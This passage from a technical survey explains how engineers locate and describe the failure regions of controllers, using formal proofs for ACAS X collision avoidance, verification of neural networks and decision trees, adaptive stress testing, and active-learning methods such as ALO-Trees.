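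The results for small networks include a narrow unsafe strip in the middle of a large safe region, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10. A slight change in the starting state there turns success into failure, and a test programme with widely spaced starting points could easily miss it. For other networks, a patch of states stayed unclassified. The researchers found that the pendulum there kept hitting the wall and bouncing off without ever falling or reaching the goal, so no number of further runs would classify those states.

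These networks were very small, and one had four layers of two neurons each. The team had trained a larger network by reinforcement learning, but it was too large for the method, so they trained small ones on data from a conventional controller. These balanced the pendulum poorly. The team also checked decision trees that imitated the large network. The output is an exact list of polytopes, but it grows with every run, so a reader would still need somebody to summarise it.

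### Proved formulas for ACAS X

Researchers studying the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X worked in the opposite order, first writing and proving readable formulas, then comparing the system with them. ACAS X warns a pilot of an approaching aircraft and recommends a vertical manoeuvre, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min" or "do not climb". It takes its advice from a large table of scores. An optimisation program filled the table using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, so engineers cannot read the reasons for the advice from the table, just as they cannot read them from a neural network.

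Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, define a near collision as two aircraft within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. For each piece of advice, they work out the positions from which the other aircraft, the intruder, cannot come that close if the pilot follows the advice. A pilot told to climb follows a parabola, accelerating upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and then climbs in a straight line. An intruder is safe if it stays below the band that the near-collision zone sweeps out along this path, because the climbing aircraft will be on the path or above it. The resulting formula has at most six cases, each an inequality in distance, height difference and speed.

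They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no near collision can occur as long as every piece of advice satisfies its formula. The proof covers any number of successive instructions and any values for the pilot's delay and acceleration within the model. It does not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse it when the table changes.

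The last step was to check the table's advice against the formulas at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. The table gives bad advice at 15,160,434,734 points (2.3%) if the pilot reacts after three seconds, and at 15,639,730,729 points (2.4%) if the pilot reacts at once. A point counts as one of these counterexamples only if the table's advice breaks the formula and some other advice would have satisfied it. The other 97.7% therefore includes both points where the advice is safe and points where no advice could be proved safe, and the published figures do not separate them. In the example of the late-braking car, the 2.3% corresponds only to the part of the failure region that the controller's delay adds.

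In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and approaching each other at 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they pass through the same altitude about ten seconds before they meet, and miss each other easily. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 70 ft of each other vertically. The ACAS X developers traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

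Many counterexamples would not end in a near collision, because the model assumes that a pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas the real system would often correct its advice a few seconds later. A table that passed at every grid point could still give bad advice between them, where ACAS X interpolates. Jeannin and colleagues show that in the middle of a grid cell, interpolation can produce advice that is not the best choice at any corner. Others have learned decision trees from simulated ACAS X failures, which gives a shorter description but no proof.

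### Checking a network against a proved envelope

Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace the table. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a network needs a thousandth of the storage and performs about as well in simulation. The comparison with the table does not cover such a network, because the network's advice may differ from the table's at any point.

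In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) check the network itself. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that gives the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe for an unlimited time. From these they derive a condition on the network alone, that its action is permitted in every state the proof covers. A solver only has to examine one decision at a time, because the proof already deals with what happens afterwards. If the network meets the condition, the unlimited guarantee holds for it too.

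If the answer is no, their program lists all the regions where the network breaks the rule. For the late-braking car, the envelope would be the tree of allowed actions, and the program would return the region where v is above 15 and d runs from v²/10 up to v + v²/10, which is exactly the set of crashes that the controller causes. In the aircraft case, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed the counterexample regions in others. The method requires a good envelope. Control theory supplies one for cruise control and collision avoidance, but not for every task engineers might give a network.

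### Replacing the network with a tree

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can replace it with a smaller model. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a network and then verifies the tree. Its program, VIPER, lets the current tree control the system, records the states the system reaches, and looks up what the network would have done in each. It then adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. VIPER gives extra weight to states where a wrong action does the most harm, which keeps the trees small. For the video game Pong, it needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

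Bastani and colleagues proved their strongest result for a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The network reached the maximum score in 50 test games, and a decision tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. They then used a solver to look for any ball that starts in the upper half of the screen, moves at or above a minimum speed and does not safely return within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the tree never loses, because each return restarts the same cycle.

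The tree had perfect test scores, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that region or by making the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

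Their other proof of correctness is weaker. They verified a three-node tree that controls a cart balancing a pole, but only for ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the motion. They had no formula for the dynamics of the original Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins.

### Why the proof does not carry over to the network

A tree that imitates a network agrees with it in most of the states visited in training, but it is still a different controller with its own failure region. Suppose someone trains a tree to imitate the late-braking car's controller, using data collected nearly all in towns at speeds below 15 m/s. The tree could end up with a single leaf, "brake now", and match the controller in almost every recorded state. A solver could then correctly prove that the tree stops the car from 20 m/s and 50 m, but the car would still crash from there with the real controller.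 The tree fails from 20% of the space and the controller from 27.5%.

Closer agreement reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a single different action can send the two controllers along different paths for the rest of the run. The tree can also fail where the network does not, as with the failure that the solver found in toy Pong. Bastani and colleagues add that they have "no way of knowing" whether the network has other failures. Similarly, the proofs about the pendulum trees do not apply to the large network they imitate.

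A guarantee carries over if the tree is an exact copy. The heating controller that dtControl compressed to three questions takes the same actions as the verified table, so the table's guarantee also holds for the tree. For a network with continuous inputs, someone would have to prove that the tree and the network agree in every relevant state, or that they differ by less than the tree's proof can tolerate. Either proof requires analysing the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

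The other solution is to replace the network with the tree as the controller, which is the purpose of VIPER. The drawbacks depend on the task. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read.

### Risk categories from a world model

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, produce much smaller trees by describing the situation instead of the controller. They begin with a world model, which lists a finite number of states and gives the probability of each next state for every action. A program calculates the risk of each state, defined as the lowest probability of breaking the safety requirement that any way of acting can achieve. The risk of an action follows from the risks of the states it may lead to. With a threshold for acceptable risk,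 every state falls into one of four categories:

- *safe*: every action has an acceptable risk;
- *critical*: some actions have an acceptable risk and others do not;
- *dangerous*: no action has an acceptable risk, but nothing has gone wrong yet;
- *unsafe*: the system has already broken the requirement.

The program then fits a decision tree that classifies every state of the model correctly. The tree therefore has 100% recall and precision within the model, and neither needs to be estimated from a sample. The same risks also define a shield.

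| Model | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one tree of the whole shield | Nodes in the tree of risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 |
| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 |

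The trees are this small partly because people chose the right quantities for them to test. For the highway, Rieder and colleagues defined quantities such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated now. These serve the same purpose as v² did for the late-braking car. The tree for the largest highway model has slightly fewer than 70 nodes, according to the paper's appendix. Some special cases in that model had no ready-made quantity. Adding one would shrink the tree drastically, but finding it takes more domain knowledge.

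None of these trees describes where a particular learned controller fails. If the invented car can brake either now or a second later, and no risk is tolerated, the dangerous states are those with d below v²/10. The critical states are those with d between v²/10 and v + v²/10, at any speed, and they make up 10% of the space. The late-braking controller crashes from only three quarters of the critical states, those above 15 m/s. The categories show where a mistake would matter, but somebody still has to check this controller's actions in the critical states to find where it makes one.

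### How hard the calculation can get

Decision trees are easier to verify than networks, but not always easy. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) considers very simple dynamics, in which the action alone determines how the state changes. Even then, if there is no time limit, whether the system reaches its goal without failing is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can decide it for every tree and every starting set.

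The proof uses a decision tree to simulate a computer. Two state variables serve as counters, and a third holds the number of the current instruction. The tree tests that number to find the instruction, and the action at the leaf adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 or jumps to another instruction. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, so a program that could verify all such trees could also decide whether any given computation ever stops. Alan Turing's work on computability shows that no program can do this.

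With a time limit, the problem becomes decidable but is *PSPACE-complete*. A program can solve it with a modest amount of memory, but it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved that way, and all known methods can take exponentially long. The number of cases can grow exponentially because a set of states that straddles one of the tree's thresholds splits in two, and the program has to follow each part separately. A tree with three leaves could in principle produce 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets after 25 decisions.

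These are worst cases, and particular trees can be much easier. Schilling and colleagues took less than seven minutes to verify a 177-node tree that flies a simulated quadrotor along a corridor. They also proved that a five-node tree can balance a pole on a cart indefinitely. The proof has no time limit because the calculation eventually stopped producing new states. They could not verify the harder task where the pole starts hanging down. In their experience, the number of nodes matters less than how often the set of possible states straddles a threshold.

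Their method follows the motion continuously, whereas VIPER's checks the state only at fixed steps. A proof that covers only those steps would not rule out a quadrotor briefly leaving its corridor between them.

### Larger systems since 2019

More recent methods can handle curved dynamics, which polytopic trees cannot. They usually start from the failed states and work backwards. Akinwande and colleagues enclose the dynamics between flat-sided bounds and use a solver to find the lowest and highest value of each variable from which the system could reach a failed state. These values define a box that contains all such states. The program repeats the calculation inside the box, where the bounds are tighter, until the box stops shrinking. For an aircraft model with six variables, this took 10 to 20 minutes for five steps back in time, and the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of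 an earlier tool's result.

Such a box describes failures briefly, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and is certain to contain every starting state that reaches a failed state in that number of steps. But five steps cover only the last moments before a failure. The inner sets, from which the system is certain to reach its target, take longer to compute. For the same aircraft they took between one and a half and five hours.

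Other work covers more kinds of controllers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) handles networks with a memory of earlier inputs, and calculates a set containing all the unsafe starts that reach a given region in five steps. *BernBRS* (November 2026) handles networks built from polynomials instead of ReLU neurons. It gives certified inner and outer sets after every round of refinement, and one of its examples is a linearised model of the running robot. It also notes that exact backward calculation is still largely limited to piecewise affine networks and takes exhaustive computation. All of these methods are still restricted to systems with a known formula and few variables.

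### Proofs about a model

Each of these proofs applies to a mathematical model of the system. The rule for the late-braking car assumes brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, and with those brakes a start at 20 m/s, 70 m from the obstacle, is certainly safe. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car by only 3 m/s every second, so it would need 87 m to stop and would hit the obstacle. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about the brakes would no longer hold.

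The ACAS X proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight, that the sensors are perfect and that the intruder has no collision avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. A theorem prover cannot check that claim about air traffic. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks modelled on ACAS X are safe as long as the aircraft's motion stays within certain bounds, but they found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those bounds. To rely on the proof, an assessor would also need flight data showing how often real aircraft exceed the bounds.

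## Learning a description from failures: near collisions in ACAS X

Engineers who cannot prove where a controller fails can still run it many times, record which runs end in failure, and fit a decision tree to the records. The proofs about ACAS X needed a simplified model of how aircraft and pilots behave, whereas this approach can test the actual software in a detailed simulator. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) learned trees from 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as in the proofs (within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically). The scores given here come from the paper's 2018 revision unless stated otherwise.

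### A table that nobody wrote by hand

ACAS X uses a table filled in by an optimisation, which Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, with a large one for a near collision and small ones for alerting the pilot, reversing earlier advice or demanding a steeper climb. The system is not a neural network and was not trained on examples, although *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes it as machine learning.

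The optimisation program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The penalty for advising "climb" in some state is the penalty for the alert plus the average penalty of the states that may follow, weighted by their probability. The program finds the advice with the lowest penalty for every state at that moment, then moves one step earlier and repeats the calculation. The full calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

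The older system, TCAS, follows rules that people wrote. For ACAS X, engineers chose a model and costs, and people have to discover the resulting behaviour afterwards. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best advice for a simplified version of the problem, the region in which the system alerts had a notch, because when two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait and see which one ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The failures of ACAS X are equally hard to foresee, so describing them is the same problem as for a trained network.

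### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation produces too few failures to learn from. In about 6 million encounters drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic, one ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700. At that rate, collecting 863 near collisions would take about 5 million simulations.

Lee and colleagues therefore used encounters from *adaptive stress testing*, a method that searches for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced it, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the full account. An encounter starts from positions and speeds drawn from the traffic model. Every second, the search program picks the random numbers that determine how the simulated pilots fly when they have no advice to follow. The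 pilots always obey advice, but only after five seconds, or three if it changes earlier advice. The program scores each encounter as follows:

- for each second, it adds the logarithm of the probability density of what the pilots did;
- if the encounter ends in a near collision, it adds a fixed bonus;
- if not, it subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely encounter that ends in a near collision scores highest. Suppose one route to a near collision needs two manoeuvres with a probability of 1/10 each, and another needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1/1,000. In base 10, the logarithms add up to −2 for the first route and −3 for the second, so the two milder manoeuvres score higher. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure, because a narrow miss scores better than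 a wide one.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which often returns to opening moves that have scored well and sometimes tries new ones. It does not need access to the internals of ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as a compiled program. Reusing the same random numbers always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by repeating the numbers that led to it.

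The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. For the other 82 starts, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether near collisions were impossible or the search had missed them.

They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same random numbers, looking for cases where only one of them failed. From 2,700 starts, they found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of the starts. The opposite search found 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22 starts. Comparing the systems this way helps separate failures that a better controller might prevent from those that no controller could. The separation is imperfect, because once the two systems give different advice, the simulated pilots may also fly differently.

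Near collisions make up 8.63% of the 10,000 encounters used for the trees, almost 500 times their share in the 6 million sampled encounters. The percentage depends on how extensively the program searched for them, so it doesn't estimate the risk in flight. Even without a search, the near-collision rate depends heavily on which encounters people simulate. The prototype with a rate of 0.017% on the first set had rates of 0.036% on a second set and 1.9% on a third.

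The simulator also exaggerates some kinds of failure. Real pilots usually get a "traffic" warning well before any advice to climb or descend, which makes them less likely to swerve towards the other aircraft. The simulated pilots do not react to these warnings, so they make sudden manoeuvres more often than real pilots do.

### Questions about a whole encounter

Each of the 10,000 records contains 77 quantities, measured once a second for 50 seconds. They include altitudes, vertical rates, the pilots' commands and the advice from ACAS X. An ordinary tree-learning program would treat the vertical rates at seconds 20 and 21 as separate variables, which makes 3,850 variables per record. The same manoeuvre performed one second later would then look like a different event to the program.

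Lee and colleagues instead let each question in the tree be about the whole record. A *grammar*, a set of rules for building expressions, defines the questions the program can choose from. In their small teaching example, an expression begins with "at some point" or "at all times", followed by a yes-or-no quantity, a comparison of a number with a threshold, or several of these joined by "and". One such expression is "at some point, an advisory is active and the vertical rate is less than 2".

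To evaluate this expression, the program checks the inner condition at every second, giving 50 yes-or-no answers. "At some point" is true if any answer is yes, and "at all times" is true if every answer is yes. The full grammar for ACAS X adds "or", "not", "whenever A, also B" and counts of seconds. It also allows each quantity to be compared only with sensible thresholds, so a vertical rate is never tested against a compass heading.

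The program, which produces what Lee and colleagues call a *grammar-based decision tree*, works from the root downwards:

1. It searches the grammar for the expression that best splits the encounters at the current node.
2. It divides the encounters according to whether the expression is true of them.
3. It repeats both steps on each group, until a group contains only one kind of outcome or the tree is four questions deep.
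4. It labels each leaf with the more common outcome among the encounters there.

There are far too many expressions to try all of. The version that performed best uses genetic programming, which starts with random expressions, favours the better ones, swaps parts between them and replaces other parts at random. It may not find the best expression, and two runs can produce different trees.

The score of an expression e, which the search tries to make as small as possible, is

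f(e) = w₁ · I + w₂ · N.

N is the expression's length, counted as the number of steps in its derivation from the grammar. I is the *Gini impurity*, which measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A group in which a share p of the encounters are near collisions has an impurity of 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if all the encounters have the same outcome and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much a longer expression must reduce the impurity to be preferred over a shorter one.

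The published formula adds the impurities of the two groups without weighting them by size, which can favour tiny groups. Suppose 10 of 100 encounters are near collisions. One expression picks out 20 encounters that include 9 of the near collisions. The impurities are 0.495 for that group and 0.025 for the rest, a total of 0.52. Another expression picks out a single near collision and leaves the other nine among the remaining 99 encounters. Its total is lower, at 0.165, so it ranks higher despite missing nine of the ten near collisions. Standard tree-learning programs weight each group's impurity by its share of the encounters, which reverses the order by giving 0.119 for the first expression and 0.164 for the second.

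Another problem is that the records contain the aircraft's positions, so the best possible question would only restate the definition of a near collision. The first version of *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* avoided this by cutting off each record five seconds before the aircraft were closest.

Other researchers have built decision trees using different temporal languages. *Interval Temporal Logic Decision Tree Learning* (2020), for example, uses relations between intervals of time instead of conditions at single moments.

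### Sudden climbs, late turns back and crossing paths

A tree four questions deep has up to 16 leaves. Lee and colleagues examined a tree with six leaves labelled as near collisions, and treated each of the six as a category of failure, described by the rule on the path to it. In categories 1 to 4, the two pilots' commanded vertical rates differ by at least 50 ft/s (3,000 ft/min) at some point. In categories 5 and 6, they never differ by that much.

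An encounter belongs to category 1 if it also meets three other conditions up to the cut-off:

- the aircraft are always more than 100 ft apart in altitude;
- at some point both are moving in the same vertical direction while pilot 1 is not flying the intended course;
- pilot 2 always commands a climb of more than 1 ft/s.

In these encounters, both aircraft are climbing and well separated until the lower one suddenly climbs much faster towards the upper one. In the published example, the climb rate jumps at 34 seconds and the near collision follows at 39 seconds. The pilot needs five seconds to react to new advice, so no advice given after the jump could help. Lee and colleagues doubt that any reasonable system could prevent these near collisions, so they resemble the late-braking car's unavoidable crashes. Only two of the 10,000 encounters are of this kind.

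In category 5, the aircraft pass through the same altitude early and then move apart. ACAS X gives no advice, because they seem to be separating safely and an unnecessary alert would disturb the pilots. The aircraft then turn back towards each other. When pilot 2 starts to follow the advice that eventually arrives, less than five seconds remain before the near collision. In the example, the aircraft cross at 19 seconds and the near collision occurs at 38 seconds. An earlier alert might have helped, but a system that alerted after every such crossing would also interrupt many harmless encounters.

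In category 6, the advice contributes to the failure. ACAS X advises the pilots at different times, and the aircraft cross in altitude before one pilot has reacted. An instruction to climb that made sense when an aircraft was the higher of the two now sends it towards the other from below. ACAS X revises the advice, but too late. In the example, the aircraft cross at 21 seconds and the near collision occurs at 39 seconds. Lee and colleagues consider such encounters rare in practice because they require a particular combination of positions and timing.

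These accounts include details that the rules do not. The rule for category 5 has four conditions: the commanded vertical rates always differ by less than 50 ft/s, pilot 2 never responds to current advice, the actual vertical rates always differ by at least 1 ft/s, and at the start of pilot 2's reaction time, aircraft 2's vertical rate differs by at least 20 ft/s from the rate advised for aircraft 1. None of these conditions requires an early crossing, so an encounter without one could satisfy the rule. The researchers saw the crossing when they looked at the encounters in the leaf. The paper's scores measure only the rule.

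The rules also treat the two aircraft differently. Both carry the same system, so swapping the labels "aircraft 1" and "aircraft 2" would not physically change an encounter, but it could move the encounter out of category 5, which depends on what pilot 2 does, and perhaps into a leaf labelled safe.

Lee and colleagues grouped near collisions by hand in the 2015 stress-testing study, which provides a partial check on the categories. Two of their groups, sudden accelerations and crossings during the pilot's reaction time, closely match categories 1 and 6. A third group consisted of aircraft turning at high rates. The rules for the six categories do not mention turning, although the grammar allowed questions about heading. The 2015 study tested an earlier prototype, so a later change to ACAS X may have removed those failures. Alternatively, they may still occur, and the tree may put some of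 them in leaves labelled safe.

All of these rules describe a complete encounter, including the pilots' commands and the system's own advice, so they sort failures after they have happened. An operator could not use them to keep aircraft out of dangerous starting states, because nobody can know at the start of an encounter whether a condition will hold "at all times".

### Near collisions that the tree misses

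Lee and colleagues repeated the learning 20 times, each time building the tree from a random 70% of the encounters and testing it on the other 30%. On average, the tree labelled 95.87% of the test encounters correctly. A rule that called every encounter safe would be right 91.37% of the time, so the tree's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

Their other scores are *macro averages*, meaning they calculated each score separately for near collisions and for safe encounters, then took the plain mean of the two. Precision averaged 0.8553 and recall 0.9053. They do not report recall for near collisions alone, the figure an assessor would need. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, recovers it.

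Let r be the share of near collisions that the tree labels correctly, and s the share of safe encounters that it labels correctly. The average recall gives

(r + s) / 2 = 0.9053, so s = 1.8106 − r.

The accuracy depends on the same two numbers, weighted by how common each outcome is:

0.0863r + 0.9137s = 0.9587.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

r = (0.9137 × 1.8106 − 0.9587) / (0.9137 − 0.0863) = 0.6956 / 0.8274 = 0.841.

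The tree therefore finds about 84% of the near collisions and 97% of the safe encounters. In a test set of 3,000 encounters with 259 near collisions, it would find 218 near collisions and label the other 41 safe. It would also label about 83 safe encounters as near collisions, so its precision is only about 72% on near collisions, compared with about 98.5% on safe encounters. The mean of these two precisions is 0.855, which agrees with the published average.

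The same calculation works for the methods Lee and colleagues used for comparison. A *random forest* combines the votes of many trees, and *naive Bayes* estimates probabilities as though the variables were independent.

| Method | Accuracy | Average recall, as published | Recall on near collisions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything safe | 91.4% | not included | 0% |
| Random forest | 92.5% | 57.8% | 16% |
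| Naive Bayes | 87.1% | 81.9% | 76% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.8% | 80.8% | 65% |
| Grammar-based decision tree | 95.9% | 90.5% | 84% |

Asking questions about the whole encounter raised a decision tree's recall from about 65% to 84%. Accuracy is an especially poor measure here, since the random forest is more accurate than naive Bayes but finds about a fifth as many near collisions.

More data alone would probably not remove all the misses. In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested the trees on the same 10,000 encounters used to build them, recording 38 quantities instead of 77. They reported a recall of 0.8875, which is consistent with the other scores only if it refers to near collisions alone. The trees therefore missed about 97 of the 863 near collisions they were built from. Lee and colleagues point out that a tree with enough questions can always fit its own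 data perfectly, but a large tree is harder to read. They stopped at four questions to keep the tree readable, which left some known failures outside the description.

These scores also apply only to the mixture of encounters that the search produced. In ordinary simulated traffic, about one encounter in 5,700 ends in a near collision. If the tree kept the same recall and false alarm rate there, false alarms would far outnumber near collisions, and precision would fall from 72% to about 0.5%. Recall could change too, because the kinds of near collision that the tree misses may be more or less common in ordinary traffic than in the search results.

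### How the developers used the categories

Before this work, experts sorted simulated near collisions by hand, which becomes slow and expensive as the data grow. The tree sorted them into groups and gave the ACAS X team an explicit rule for each group. Lee and colleagues report that the team used the results to understand the near collisions and inform development. The categories also suggest different responses. The failures in category 1 are probably beyond any collision avoidance system. For category 5, the question is how many extra alerts to accept in exchange for an earlier warning. The failures in category 6 concern the timing of the system's advice.

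To decide which response is worthwhile, the developers also need to know how often each kind of encounter happens. Lee and colleagues note that the developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then alert more often in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. The tree doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real traffic, so the developers have to rely on traffic models and experts' knowledge of how pilots fly.

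Stress testing also exposed a flaw that could be described without a tree. In some encounters with three aircraft, ACAS X gave all three the same vertical rate to fly, so they converged horizontally without separating vertically. The systems coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it in both TCAS and ACAS X.

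In September 2018, the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues state that their stress-testing results contributed to the certification case. The case also drew on large sets of simulated encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. Stress testing added information about the circumstances in which the remaining near collisions occur.

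The tree does not prove where near collisions can or cannot occur. The region it describes is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, because it leaves out about 16% of the near collisions in the tests, and about 28% of the encounters it includes are safe. In the leaves labelled safe, about one test encounter in 65 still ended in a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues, by contrast, proved that no near collision can occur in their safe regions as long as their model holds. Even a statistical bound on how often the tree would miss near collisions in flight would require test encounters drawn at random from realistic traffic, and these came from a search for failures.

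## Choosing tests that locate the edge of a failure region

The search that produced the ACAS X encounters targeted likely near collisions, not the edge between failing and safe starting states. But a decision tree's thresholds depend mostly on the few tests closest to that edge, and random tests are seldom close to it.

At 20 m/s, the late-braking car crashes if it starts less than 60 m from the obstacle. Suppose engineers do not know this threshold and test 20 random distances between 0 and 150 m. On average, a gap of about 14 m will separate the longest distance that led to a crash from the shortest that did not, and the threshold could lie anywhere in it. An engineer who starts at 75 m and always tests the middle of the remaining gap narrows the gap to 1.2 m in seven tests, while random testing would need about 255.

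Rare failures make random testing even less efficient. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested four well-trained controllers on standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each controller failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. A thousand random tests of the best one would more likely than not find no failures. Tests can also be slow. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) study a network system that takes about four and a half minutes per run, so a thousand runs take about three days.

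With several variables there is no single gap to halve, so a program needs a model of where the edge probably lies. *Active learning* starts with a few random tests and then repeats a loop:

1. Fit a model to the results so far.
2. Choose the test whose result would add the most information.
3. Run it.
4. Add the result to the data and fit the model again.

### ALO-Trees

*Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop to describe bugs in robot software. Its program, ALO-Trees, starts from one input that makes the software break a safety requirement and looks for the general condition under which the software fails. Robot messages can have thousands of fields, so an older method first picks out the fields that matter. The first round of tests is then spread evenly over the values of those fields.

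To choose later tests, the program predicts the result of each candidate with the current tree and estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. It uses two distances: a, to the nearest past test that had the predicted result, and b, to the nearest past test that had the opposite result. Each gives one source of uncertainty:

- *Lack of support.* The factor (1 + 1/a)/2 falls from 1 at a distance of 1 towards 1/2 far from any supporting test.
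- *Confusion.* The factor b/(a + b) is small when a test with the opposite result is close by.

The estimated probability is the square root of the product of the two factors. The program runs the candidate with the highest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 1 when the probability is 1/2. Three invented candidates illustrate this choice.

| Candidate | a | b | Probability that the prediction is right | Entropy |
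|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside a known region | 2 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Midway between opposite results | 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Far from every test | 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The program therefore explores empty parts of the space as well as refining the edge it has already found. If it has found very few failures, it first samples near them until it has enough to fit a tree.

Besides the usual comparisons of one variable with a number, ALO-Trees can check whether two variables are equal, or whether a weighted sum x + p·y or a product x·y is below a constant. Hutchison and colleagues chose these forms based on nearly a decade of testing more than 20 autonomous systems. For example, software that reserves memory for a table may crash when width times height exceeds a limit, which an ALO-Tree can express as a single check. To find that check, the tree-building program pairs neighbouring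 tests with opposite results, takes the midpoint of each pair, and looks for a formula that fits as many midpoints as possible.

The program then prunes the tree in two steps. The first, which is standard, removes branches that add little accuracy and keeps the simplest tree that scores within one standard deviation of the best. The second can replace a question with one of those below it. An early question such as "is x less than y?" may have been the best one available when the program chose it, but it may become redundant once later questions locate the real edges.

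Hutchison and colleagues evaluated ALO-Trees on faults from a self-driving cargo vehicle, a small wheeled robot called Husky and the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. Instead of running the robots, they rewrote each fault as a short Python function, based on the code or the bug report. They ran ALO-Trees 120 times per fault and scored each description on 1,000 random inputs, of which at least 10% triggered the fault and at least 10% did not. The score was *balanced accuracy*, another name for the average recall used for the ACAS X trees.

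ALO-Trees needed 35% to 50% fewer tests than an earlier method that lists the failing values of each field separately, not counting the search for relevant fields, which both methods share. It also described all but two of the faults more accurately. For one ArduPilot bug, it produced a decision tree with three conditions that closely matches the code. One threshold was 4,500.00007, which a programmer would have written as 4,500.

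One exception was a fault that occurs unless two inputs are the sine and cosine of the same angle. The safe inputs form a circle, which none of the available questions can describe, and both methods failed on it. The other has several separate triggers involving nine variables, which may be too many for ALO-Trees. Hutchison and colleagues argue that such faults are rare because most faults depend on only one or two fields.

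### Whether trained controllers have simple edges

ALO-Trees works well on these faults because a programmer wrote the faulty condition, usually as a short comparison. The edge of a neural network's failure region instead results from the weights and from how the system moves over many steps. None of the program's questions can trace even the late-braking car's edge, d = v + v²/10, unless an engineer supplies the whole right-hand side as an extra variable.

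The task itself may make the edges of some failure regions simpler. Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of controllers trained with eight algorithms on three tasks. Many failures formed solid blocks around difficult starts, such as those with a high initial speed, and these blocks appeared in similar places whichever algorithm had trained the controller. A short rule could describe such a block, but it would miss the isolated failures that also appeared away from the difficult starts.

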